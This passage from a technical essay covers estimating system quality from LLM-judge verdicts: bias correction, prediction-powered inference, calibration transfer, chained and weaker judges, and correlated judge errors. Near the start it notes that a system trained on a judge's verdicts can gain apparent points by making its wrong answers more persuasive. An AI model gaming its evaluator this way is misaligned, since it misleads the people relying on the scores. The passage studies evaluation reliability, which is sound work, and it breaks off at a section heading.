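With t − f = 0.70, a true gain of ten points raises the pass rate by seven points, from 0.62 to 0.69. Since t − f is at most 1, constant judge errors can shrink a true gain but cannot inflate it. Apart from sampling noise, they also can't produce a gain when there is no true one. This is partly reassuring for people who compare systems by raw pass rates, but a small real improvement can disappear in the noise.

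The comfort depends on the word "constant". If t and f change as well, the difference in pass rates has two more terms:

p₂ − p₁ = (t₁ − f₁)(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ₂(t₂ − t₁) + (1 − θ₂)(f₂ − f₁)

An inflated gain has to come from one of these terms or from chance. The developer's new version gained six points without being right more often because its wrong answers were more persuasive, so its gain came from the last term. Training a system on the judge's verdicts is an obvious way to produce such a change.

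### How many calibration items, and of which kind

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration items bring the interval's total length below 0.1 for a judge with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 and unlimited judged outputs. This is too optimistic as a general guide, because the example assumes a pass rate of 0.30, which equals f. The estimated true score is therefore zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Even in this case, their formula gives a length of about 0.13 when the items are evenly split. If the same judge scored a system that was right half the time, an interval of length 0.1 would require roughly 640 items.

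The split between good and bad items matters too. When the judge is fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of about

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[f / (1 − t)]

To apply the rule, the evaluator labels a small pilot set (the suggested size is ten items of each kind), roughly estimates t and f, and divides the remaining budget accordingly. In the running example, the rule assigns 186 of the 400 items to wrong answers and 214 to right ones, close to an even split. For a system with a true score of 0.95, it assigns 72 and 328. With unlimited judged outputs, this allocation would narrow the interval from ±0.057 to ±0.045.

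Calibration is difficult in practice because nobody knows whether an output is good or bad until somebody has labelled it. Looking for bad outputs among those the judge rejected would distort the estimates of t and f, because the calibration set would contain too many of the errors the judge catches and too few of those it misses. The evaluator would have to reweight the items or find bad outputs without using the judge.

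An evaluator who can afford 400 human labels could skip the judge and report the share of outputs that people accepted. In the running example, 400 labels on randomly chosen outputs would give ±0.048, which is better than the corrected judge's ±0.057 and about equal to what that judge could achieve with unlimited judged outputs. Lee and colleagues show that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct more than about 85% of the time for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judged outputs and a true score of one half. A judge that is correct 90% of the time beats human labels for true scores between about 0.17 and 0.83.

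They placed seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on this map using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models' answers. None was good enough. The much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. It is hard to predict which of two answers a particular user will prefer, and some of the "errors" are probably differences in taste.

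Correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by win rate, using a random 10% of the Chatbot Arena data for calibration, and repeated this 100 times for each judge. The table shows how often the estimated ranking matched the human one exactly.

| Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
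| GPT-4.1, with 40% of the data for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already put the models in nearly the right order, and correcting each model's score with its own small calibration set added more noise than the bias it removed. An evaluator who only wants to know which system is better may benefit from checking the raw scores too, if there is evidence that the judge treats the systems alike.

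The correction extends to scales with more than two grades. The evaluator replaces t and f with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to outputs that deserve each grade, and inverts the table. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers, a judge that gave too many middle grades rated 312 of 1,000 papers "weak accept" when only 250 deserved it, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. But a table for six grades has 30 free entries instead of two, and each grade needs enough calibration items of its own.

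### Prediction-powered inference

There is another way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. The evaluator picks some outputs at random for people to label, calculates how far the judge is off on average, and adds this difference to the judge's overall average:

θ = (mean judge score on all outputs) + (mean of human minus judge on the labelled subset)

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose people label 400 random outputs of the system in the example and accept 240 of them. The judge passes 216 of these 240 and 32 of the other 160, or 248 in total. The mean difference between the human and judge labels is (240 − 248) / 400 = −0.02, so the estimate is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60. The method doesn't require t and f, and it works equally well with grades or decimal scores.

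A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight λ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the estimate as the human average on the labelled subset, plus λ times the difference between the judge's averages on the unlabelled and the labelled outputs. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves only the human average. The software chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a useless judge does little harm. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6.

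The following table compares the methods on the example, with 400 labels on random outputs in addition to the 2,000 judged ones.

| Method | Result | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.62 ± 0.021 | The judge's errors happen to cancel |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.60 ± 0.057 | t and f are the same for the labelled and the judged outputs |
| Human labels alone | 0.60 ± 0.048 | The labelled outputs are a random sample |
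| Prediction-powered inference | 0.60 ± 0.042 | The mean difference between human and judge is the same for both sets of outputs |
| PPI++ | 0.60 ± 0.037 | The labelled and judged outputs have the same mix and the same judge behaviour |

Rogan–Gladen has the widest interval because it uses the labelled outputs only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share that people accepted (60%), which is good evidence about θ if the labelled outputs are a random sample.

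Rogan–Gladen ignores the share of right answers in the calibration set, which is an advantage if that set is not representative of the items being evaluated. Suppose the evaluator had instead used an old calibration set, built so that half its answers were right, with the same t and f. The judge would pass 55% of it, so the mean difference would be −0.05, and prediction-powered inference would give 0.57. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.60. Lee and colleagues simulated such shifts by holding the true score at 0.5 and varying the share of right answers in the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75. Of the five estimators they compared, including prediction-powered inference, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

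Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), although they favour a method closer to prediction-powered inference. On 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals from both their method and Rogan–Gladen contained the true value about as often as they should. Their method's interval was ±0.015, compared with ±0.135 for Rogan–Gladen. The judge's J was only about 0.41, and Rogan–Gladen had to reduce the judge's continuous scores to yes or no. But when the researchers changed the share of positive cases to 30% or 70% in the calibration set and left it at about 51% in the test set, their method was off by 0.14 in one direction or the other, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007.

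Whether Rogan–Gladen makes weaker assumptions than prediction-powered inference depends on where the labels come from. If people label a fresh random sample of the outputs under evaluation, prediction-powered inference needs no assumptions about the judge, because random sampling ensures that the mean difference is representative. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels come from somewhere else, but then someone has to justify assuming that t and f have stayed the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change them. They suggest estimating t and f separately for, say, short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results.

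### Working with few labels

Many evaluations have dozens of labels rather than hundreds. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested prediction-powered versions of nine common statistical tests for these small label sets and recommends at least 30 human labels per system, with an absolute minimum of 15. People should label a random sample that nobody has used to improve the judge's prompt. Rewording the prompt after looking at even a few disagreements will make the judge seem more accurate on the labelled items than it is elsewhere.

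How much the judge adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. Arawjo gives the effective number of labels as

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

where N_lab is the number of labelled outputs and N the total. In the running example ρ² is about 0.5, so the 400 labels are worth about 685. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth the trouble from about ρ² = 0.4, where it adds roughly half again to the effective number of labels, and that below 0.2 one might as well ignore it. (When the judge is weaker than the system it scores, there is also a theoretical limit on how many labels it can save.)

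The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with humans. Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that did not really differ, and counted how often a test on the raw judge scores found a significant difference. For ratings on a scale, these false alarms were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often describe as almost perfect. This happens because a judge with little random error produces narrow intervals, so even a slight bias towards one condition becomes statistically significant. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced false alarms, but a judge with a κ of 0.81 could still cause them in about 37% of comparisons.

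Arawjo also constructed an example in which a student adds rules for plain writing to a feedback tool and has a judge give 60 outputs from each version a score out of 25. The new version is actually 1.5 points better, but its answers are shorter and the judge scores longer answers higher. The difference in raw scores is −0.08, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The judge appears excellent when checked against 15 human labels per version, with an agreement of 0.83. Prediction-powered inference with the same labels gives a difference of +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, and corrects for the length bias even if the student doesn't suspect it.

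*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) deals with scarce labels by limiting how bad, or how good, the judge can be. The method finds the values of θ, t and f that make all the observed verdicts most probable, while restricting t and f to ranges derived from the labelled data. If the judge passed 18 of 20 outputs that people accepted, for instance, t has to lie between about 0.78 and 0.94. These are 75% ranges, so they will often exclude the true value and bias the estimate, but they also make it vary less from sample to sample. The mean squared error, which reflects both bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than for comparable methods. It was up to about 30% lower than the best alternative when outputs were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

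That tradeoff seems fair for someone who wants the best single guess from 50 labels. It is less attractive for a traceable result, where an interval that reflects the actual uncertainty matters more than a slightly better point estimate.

Sometimes the evaluator only has to decide whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, instead of correcting the score. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 20% of good outputs. The judge would then flag 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the outputs of a system exactly at the limit. The test subtracts a safety margin from this figure, calculated from the same three variance terms as before, to keep the chance of approving a system that exceeds the limit to at most 5%.

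The margin can be large. With 10,000 judged outputs and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the flagged share would have to be below about 31% for a system to pass. A system would then need a true failure rate of about 16% to have an even chance of passing. If t and f were known exactly, 24% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and it arises because t and f are estimated from only 100 labels. They also found that prediction-powered methods detect safe systems more often than their own method does. They defend the explicit error rates on the grounds that an evaluator can use them to choose a judge and identify what is wrong with it.

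### Borrowing a calibration from another system

Labels are expensive, so it is natural to estimate t and f once and use them for every system the judge scores. Fiedler examines what happens when the judge's error rates differ between systems. If an evaluator corrects system A's pass rate with error rates from system B, the resulting error in θ is

[θ_A(t_A − t_B) + (1 − θ_A)(f_A − f_B)] / (t_B − f_B)

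The numerator is the change in the pass rate caused by the judge treating the two systems differently, and dividing by J magnifies it. A five-point difference in both t and f becomes a seven-point error in the true score when J = 0.70, and a 14-point error when J = 0.35.

Fiedler tried this on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with the answer key as the reference. The judge saw the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without their final answers, and had to decide whether it led to the correct one. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

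| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, with the same number of labels as the shared calibration | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| PPI++, with twice as many labels | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

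The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's rates therefore made an already wrong comparison much worse, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the interval was useless. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and neither of its intervals contained the true value.

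Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, and being suspicious of a shared calibration if that difference is clearly not zero. This would have caught the biology case but not the mathematics one, where the two models were practically tied, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the shared calibration still gave Qwen a significant lead of nine points. If a new system's answers simply look better, so that t and f both rise by five points, J stays the same but the corrected score is still too high. Evaluators should therefore compare t and f separately.

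So t and f describe a judge on a particular task with a particular system's outputs. The judge may also change over time, even if the systems don't.

### Checking whether a calibration carries over

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing a borrowed calibration before relying on it. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and collected answers from five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt. The other four were a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The reference was GPT-5, which scored each answer from 0 to 100 and cost about 16 times as much.

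The method converts judge scores to reference scores with a curve rather than a single formula. The curve is fitted to a labelled sample from the base system so that a higher judge score never converts to a lower reference score. One version also uses answer length, since judges often give long answers higher scores. The method then applies the curve to all of a system's answers, averages the results, and adds the mean remaining error on the labelled answers, much as in prediction-powered inference.

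Without correction, the 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. With correction, they contained it about 95% of the time, excluding the deliberately bad system. When the scores were converted but the calibration curve was treated as exact, the intervals contained the true value only 15–52% of the time, because they left out the uncertainty of the calibration. The raw judge scores were on the wrong scale but still ranked systems well, putting 91% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94% after correction.

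The experiment is good evidence that the statistical method recovers a reference score from a cheap judge. But it uses GPT-5's average score as the true value, and nobody compared GPT-5 with people, so the traceability chain ends at a model.

To check whether the calibration carries over to a new system, the evaluator does the following:

1. Fit the conversion curve on labelled answers from the base system, and leave it unchanged from then on.
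2. Draw a random sample of the new system's answers (Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200) and get reference scores for them.
3. Convert the judge's score for each of these answers with the old curve, and subtract the result from the reference score. The difference is the residual.
4. Average the residuals and test whether the mean differs from zero. Landesberg and Narayan tested four systems, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and required a p-value below 0.0125.
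5. If the mean is compatible with zero, use the old calibration for this system. If it isn't, calibrate again with the new system's labels, or decline to report an absolute score.

Three of the systems passed. The deliberately bad one had a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the old calibration scored it an average of 31 points higher than GPT-5 did. It still ranked last, and Landesberg and Narayan would report its rank but not its score. In a separate test on programming tasks, with unit tests as the reference, the check showed that GPT-4o mini's converted scores for its own code were 6.5 points too high.

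A shift of 31 points is easy to detect, but a sample of this size can easily miss an error of a few points, which is the size of the gains developers usually report. For the judge in the running example, with 100 labels and a threshold of 0.0125, the check would miss a nine-point shift about half the time. With 200 labels, it would miss a six-point shift about as often. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the calibration is accurate enough to support a claimed gain of three points. The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel, for example if the judge scores long answers too high and short ones too low. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately for ten bands of scores, but this takes more labels.

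Evaluators can avoid some of this by using the check to correct the score instead of treating it as pass or fail. The labels from step 2 already provide an estimate of the shift, the mean residual, along with its uncertainty. Adding the mean residual to the new system's converted score, and its uncertainty to the interval, gives a prediction-powered estimate that is valid for that system whether or not the old calibration carried over. Landesberg and Narayan prefer a full recalibration because this adjustment corrects only the average, but that is enough for a claim about a system's average score.

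## Chains of several judges, and judges weaker than the model they score

When an accurate judge is too expensive to score every output, an evaluator can calibrate it against people, calibrate a cheaper judge against it, and use the cheaper judge for most of the scoring. A laboratory weight links a shop scale to the kilogram in much the same way. But the link between the two judges can fail in ways that don't show up in the calibration data.

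### A chain with two links

Suppose the strong judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.20 against people. Against the strong judge, the cheap judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30, so it accepts 90% of the outputs that the strong judge accepts and 30% of those that the strong judge rejects. If s is the share of outputs that the strong judge would accept, then

s = 0.20 + 0.70θ

p = 0.30 + 0.60s = 0.42 + 0.42θ

A system with a true score of 0.50 therefore gets a pass rate of 0.63 from the cheap judge. The evaluator corrects for the links in reverse order: (0.63 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.55, and then (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.50. Stopping after the first step gives 0.55, the share the strong judge would accept. Landesberg and Narayan stop there because their benchmark's reference scores came from GPT-5.

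The combined J is the product of the two links' values, 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. An error of 0.01 in the pass rate becomes an error of about 0.024 in θ. A third link with a J of 0.70 would raise the error in θ to 0.034.

Each link also adds sampling error. With 2,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration items of each kind per link, the 95% interval is ±0.11, compared with about ±0.06 for the strong judge alone. Verdicts from the strong judge cost less than human labels, so the evaluator might calibrate the cheap judge on 5,000 items of each kind, which would narrow the interval to ±0.07. As with a single judge, 400 human labels on a random sample of the system's own outputs would give a narrower interval (±0.05). The chain is useful mainly when human labels exist for earlier systems and the evaluator cannot afford new ones.

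### When the chain holds for another system

In that case the evaluator has to assume that the strong judge's error rates have stayed the same, and that, given the strong judge's verdict, the cheap judge's verdict doesn't depend on whether the output is right. For example, among the answers the strong judge accepted, the cheap judge must accept the wrong ones at the same rate as the right ones.

Suppose the evaluator calibrated the cheap judge on 1,000 outputs, half of which were right. The strong judge accepted 450 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The cheap judge accepted 495 of these 550 outputs and 135 of the other 450, which gives the rates above. But these totals don't show which answers the cheap judge accepted. The table gives three possibilities and the score the chain would report in each case for a new system with a true score of 0.80.

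| Cheap judge's behaviour | t and f against people | Correlation of the two judges' errors | New system's pass rate | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the strong judge's verdict | 0.84 and 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.756 | 0.80 |
| Repeats all of the strong judge's mistakes | 0.79 and 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.726 | 0.73 |
| Avoids many of the strong judge's mistakes | 0.98 and 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.840 | 1.00 |

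In the second row, the cheap judge accepts all 100 wrong answers that the strong judge accepted and rejects all 50 right answers that the strong judge rejected, so a true gain of 30 points looks like 23. In the third row, the cheap judge accepts only 50 of those 100 wrong answers but 45 of those 50 right ones. It is much more accurate than the chain assumes, so the same gain looks like 50 points.

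The chain fails in these cases because the cheap judge's rates, measured against the strong judge, are averages over right and wrong answers, and the mix changes with the true score. Of the outputs the strong judge accepts, 82% are right when the true score is 0.50 and 95% when it is 0.80.

All three cheap judges produce identical calibration data. Distinguishing them requires human labels on outputs that both the cheap judge and the strong judge have scored. An evaluator with enough of those labels could calibrate the cheap judge directly against them and drop the strong judge from the chain.

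### What agreement between models is worth

Evaluators also use a second model to confirm the first one's verdicts. Suppose half of a system's answers are right. When the strong judge accepts an answer, the probability that it is right rises from 50% to 82%. If a second, equally good judge makes its mistakes independently and also accepts the answer, the probability rises to 95%. But if the second judge is the cheap one from the first row of the table, the probability stays at 82%. The cheap judge is a valid stand-in for the strong judge because its verdict contains no information about the truth beyond what the strong judge's verdict gives, and for the same reason it can't serve as a check on the strong judge.

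Real models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third if models chose at random among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

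Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. In a separate test, nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores.

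Neither study measured directly how often judges make the same wrong judgment about the same pair of answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did, and converted the average correlation of the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ stays the same as n grows, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. These are the results on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences:

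| Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All six and the five open-weight models, one prompt each | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

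The effective number measures how much the average vote varies, and is a weak indicator of whether the majority is right. The three frontier judges from different companies were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, yet had the most accurate majority vote. But counting their votes as separate observations leads to overconfidence. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten open-weight judges preferred the better answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when treating each pair as one observation.

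In the same study, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.07. The correlation would be about 0.22 if an open-weight judge that is right 66% of the time depended on the truth only through the verdict of a frontier judge that is right 92% of the time. A real chain from one to the other would therefore be closer to the third row of the earlier table, where the correction exaggerates gains.

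Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If 4% of the RewardBench labels were wrong, and each frontier judge independently made real mistakes on another 4% of pairs, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of about 0.46. Their correlation with an open-weight judge would be about 0.09. Both figures are fairly close to the measured ones, even though the judges in this scenario share no blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the open-weight judges, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference. Each frontier judge in the group of three disagreed with only about 30 of the 400 labels, so experts could settle the question by reviewing those pairs.

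*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) leaves a similar question open. It compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper kind of judge, and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions and disagreement among the raters as possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

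### Judges weaker than the model they score

When a new model outperforms all earlier ones, the available judges may be less capable than the model they score. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out what can go wrong and how much a correction can help.

A weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers are used as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge is also wrong on the 15 questions A gets wrong, and because there are only two options, their answers match. A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95. B shares only five wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 80 + 5 = 85, although it answered ten more questions correctly than A.

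The proof requires two answer options and models that correctly answer every question the judge answers correctly. Real cases are less extreme. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on the question set MMLU, supplied the answer key for the ten best models of July 2024, their order changed considerably but did not fully reverse. Kim and colleagues saw the same tendency on Helm, where judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

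High agreement with people gives little protection against wrong scores and rankings. If the judge and the reference agree on a share r of the outputs, the pass rate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r, because all the disagreements could go in the same direction. With 85% agreement, one system's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low, so a correct ranking is guaranteed only for systems more than 30 points apart. To guarantee it for a difference of two points, agreement would have to exceed 99% for each system.

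This is the worst case, and judges usually do better when systems differ clearly. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, four judges' rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 with a ranking based on verifiable results. The judges were less accurate at ranking the 11 best agents, which were nearly equal. Two frontier judges about as capable as the best agents ranked these 11 no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a stronger judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

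Human labels can remove the bias, and the remaining question is how many of them a judge can save. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many outputs the judge scores, it can multiply the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is once more the correlation between judge and reference scores, as in Arawjo's formula for the effective number of labels. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge at best doubles the value of each label.

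The case of a judge that catches every wrong answer shows why. Its only mistakes are rejections of right answers, so if it makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at least half of its rejections are false alarms. For this judge, ρ² equals t times the share of rejections that are justified, so ρ² is at most one half. Real judges also miss errors. In the running example, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, ρ² was about 0.5 for a system with a true score of 0.60. In every thousand answers from a system with a true score of 0.95, the same judge would reject 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. Then ρ² falls to 0.20, and 100 labels are worth only 125.

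High agreement with the reference doesn't show that a judge will save labels either. If a system's true score is 0.90, a judge that accepts 90% of its answers at random would agree with the reference on 82% of them. The judge's average would also be correct, but using it would not reduce the number of labels needed.

The limit of two depends on several assumptions:

- People label a random sample, and the estimate has to be unbiased.
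- The judge's agreement with the reference is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. This is a sensible definition of a "weaker" judge only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.
- The scores are yes or no. For decimal scores, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.

If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could at best quadruple the value of the labels. A judge that can run the code or read a reference solution has an easier task than the model and may reach this range. Labelling more of the difficult outputs can also help a little.

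The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate. The proof doesn't depend on these models, which are now obsolete, and the condition still applies whenever the best affordable judge is weaker than the new model.

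### Judging the judges by consistency

Because labels are expensive, some researchers try to assess judges without them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, which tests only whether a judge contradicts itself. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares six answers in pairs, in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. SAGE measures the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the answers changes the outcome, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

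Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its preference in 25% of pairs when all the answers came from the same model and were therefore hard to tell apart. On average, at least 4.1 of its 30 verdicts had to change to remove the contradictions between them. If the answers have a true order of quality, correct verdicts can't contradict each other, so at least 14% of these verdicts were wrong.

This test is a useful minimum, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score. Feng, Wang and colleagues also present human inconsistency, 33% on the same hard pairs, as a reason to distrust human labels. However, different people saw the two orders of each pair, so that figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

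SAGE also relies on human labels. Its main evidence of validity is that the inconsistency of 13 models correlates at about 0.8 to 0.9 with their error rates on two labelled benchmarks. This is good evidence that less consistent models tend to be worse judges on this kind of task, but we can't use it to work out t and f for any of them. Consistency also depends on the material. Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and found that most of 16 judges changed their verdicts more often on a harder benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often.

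Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test consistency first and compare a judge with people only if it passes. Their results on judges of AI-generated images show why the second step is necessary. The share of variation in the estimated quality that did not come from estimation error was 0.80 to 0.96, well above their threshold of 0.70, yet the correlation with human scores was close to zero. (The same judges failed another consistency test, in which small changes to the prompt altered their behaviour.)

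Comparing several judges has similar limits. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) jointly estimates model quality and each judge's reliability from the judges' pairwise verdicts alone. Such a scheme treats a judge as reliable if its verdicts fit the common ranking. If most judges prefer long answers, a judge that ignores length will look unreliable. The paper reports that its method agrees with human preferences better than unweighted voting does, but this evidence again comes from human labels.

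*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) makes a more modest claim. It finds every combination of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including combinations where the judges share errors. For example, if two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 30% of outputs, at least one judge must be wrong on 15% or more of all outputs. This method can show that at least one judge is bad, but it can never rule out that both are wrong wherever they agree.

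There is a mathematical reason why more verdicts don't help. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider a common model of pairwise judging:

log-odds of preferring a to b = quality of a − quality of b + c(x_a − x_b)

Here x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers. (The full model also has a term for the order of the answers.) Adding any amount to the quality of all elaborate answers and subtracting it from c leaves every prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the judge is biased towards elaborate answers or those answers are better. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, all values of c fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. A "debiased" ranking from such data depends on an assumption built into the software.

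Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. The evaluator can present the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. A consistent preference for one version reveals the bias. This requires no labels, but the evaluator has to know that the two versions are equally good. Alternatively, the evaluator can use a few items with trusted labels to test whether the correction improves the ranking. With at least ten such items, this test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although the sample was small enough that the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

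### Can calibration remove the circularity?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that it cannot. They use "semantic laundering" for cases where a model's guess is treated as an observation because it passed through a trusted interface. For example, an agent calls an "expert tool" to assess a risk. The tool is another language model, but the agent's software records its reply, "high risk", as if it had come from a sensor.

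Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem rests on three assumptions. The software treats statements from agents and tools as interchangeable, it accepts every tool's output as an observation, and model-generated statements can influence what it accepts as true. Under these assumptions, the software can accept one model's claim because another model made a claim of the same kind, without any new fact about the world. They conclude that neither better models nor calibration of the evaluator can solve the problem.

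The part about calibration doesn't follow if the calibration uses outside labels. Romanchuk and Bondar define a step that adds justification as one that introduces new observations, and a panel's verdicts on a random sample of outputs are new observations. The panel's verdicts show how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, which is why the judge's acceptance of an answer can raise the probability that the answer is right from 50% to 82%. An evaluator who uses the judge this way also violates the theorem's second assumption, because they give the judge's verdict only as much weight as its measured error rates justify.

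A true score is a share, and 2,000 weak verdicts with known error rates can support a fairly precise estimate of it. Romanchuk and Bondar could object that each verdict is only a model's opinion, which they would always class as weak evidence. That is often fair for a single verdict. However, the sensors and databases they accept as sources of observations also make mistakes, and people trust them because somebody has checked them.

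The argument does apply when the calibration labels come from another model. In the two-link example, an evaluator who had no human labels and compared the cheap judge with the strong one on a million outputs would still report 0.55 for a system whose true score is 0.50.

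## When the judge is related to the system it scores

A judge is related to the system it scores if it is the same model, the source of that model's training data, a descendant of either, or a member of the same family. Errors that a judge makes equally often on every system can shrink a gain but not inflate it. A related judge may err more often on some systems than on others, so its errors could inflate a gain.

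### The parts of a reported gain

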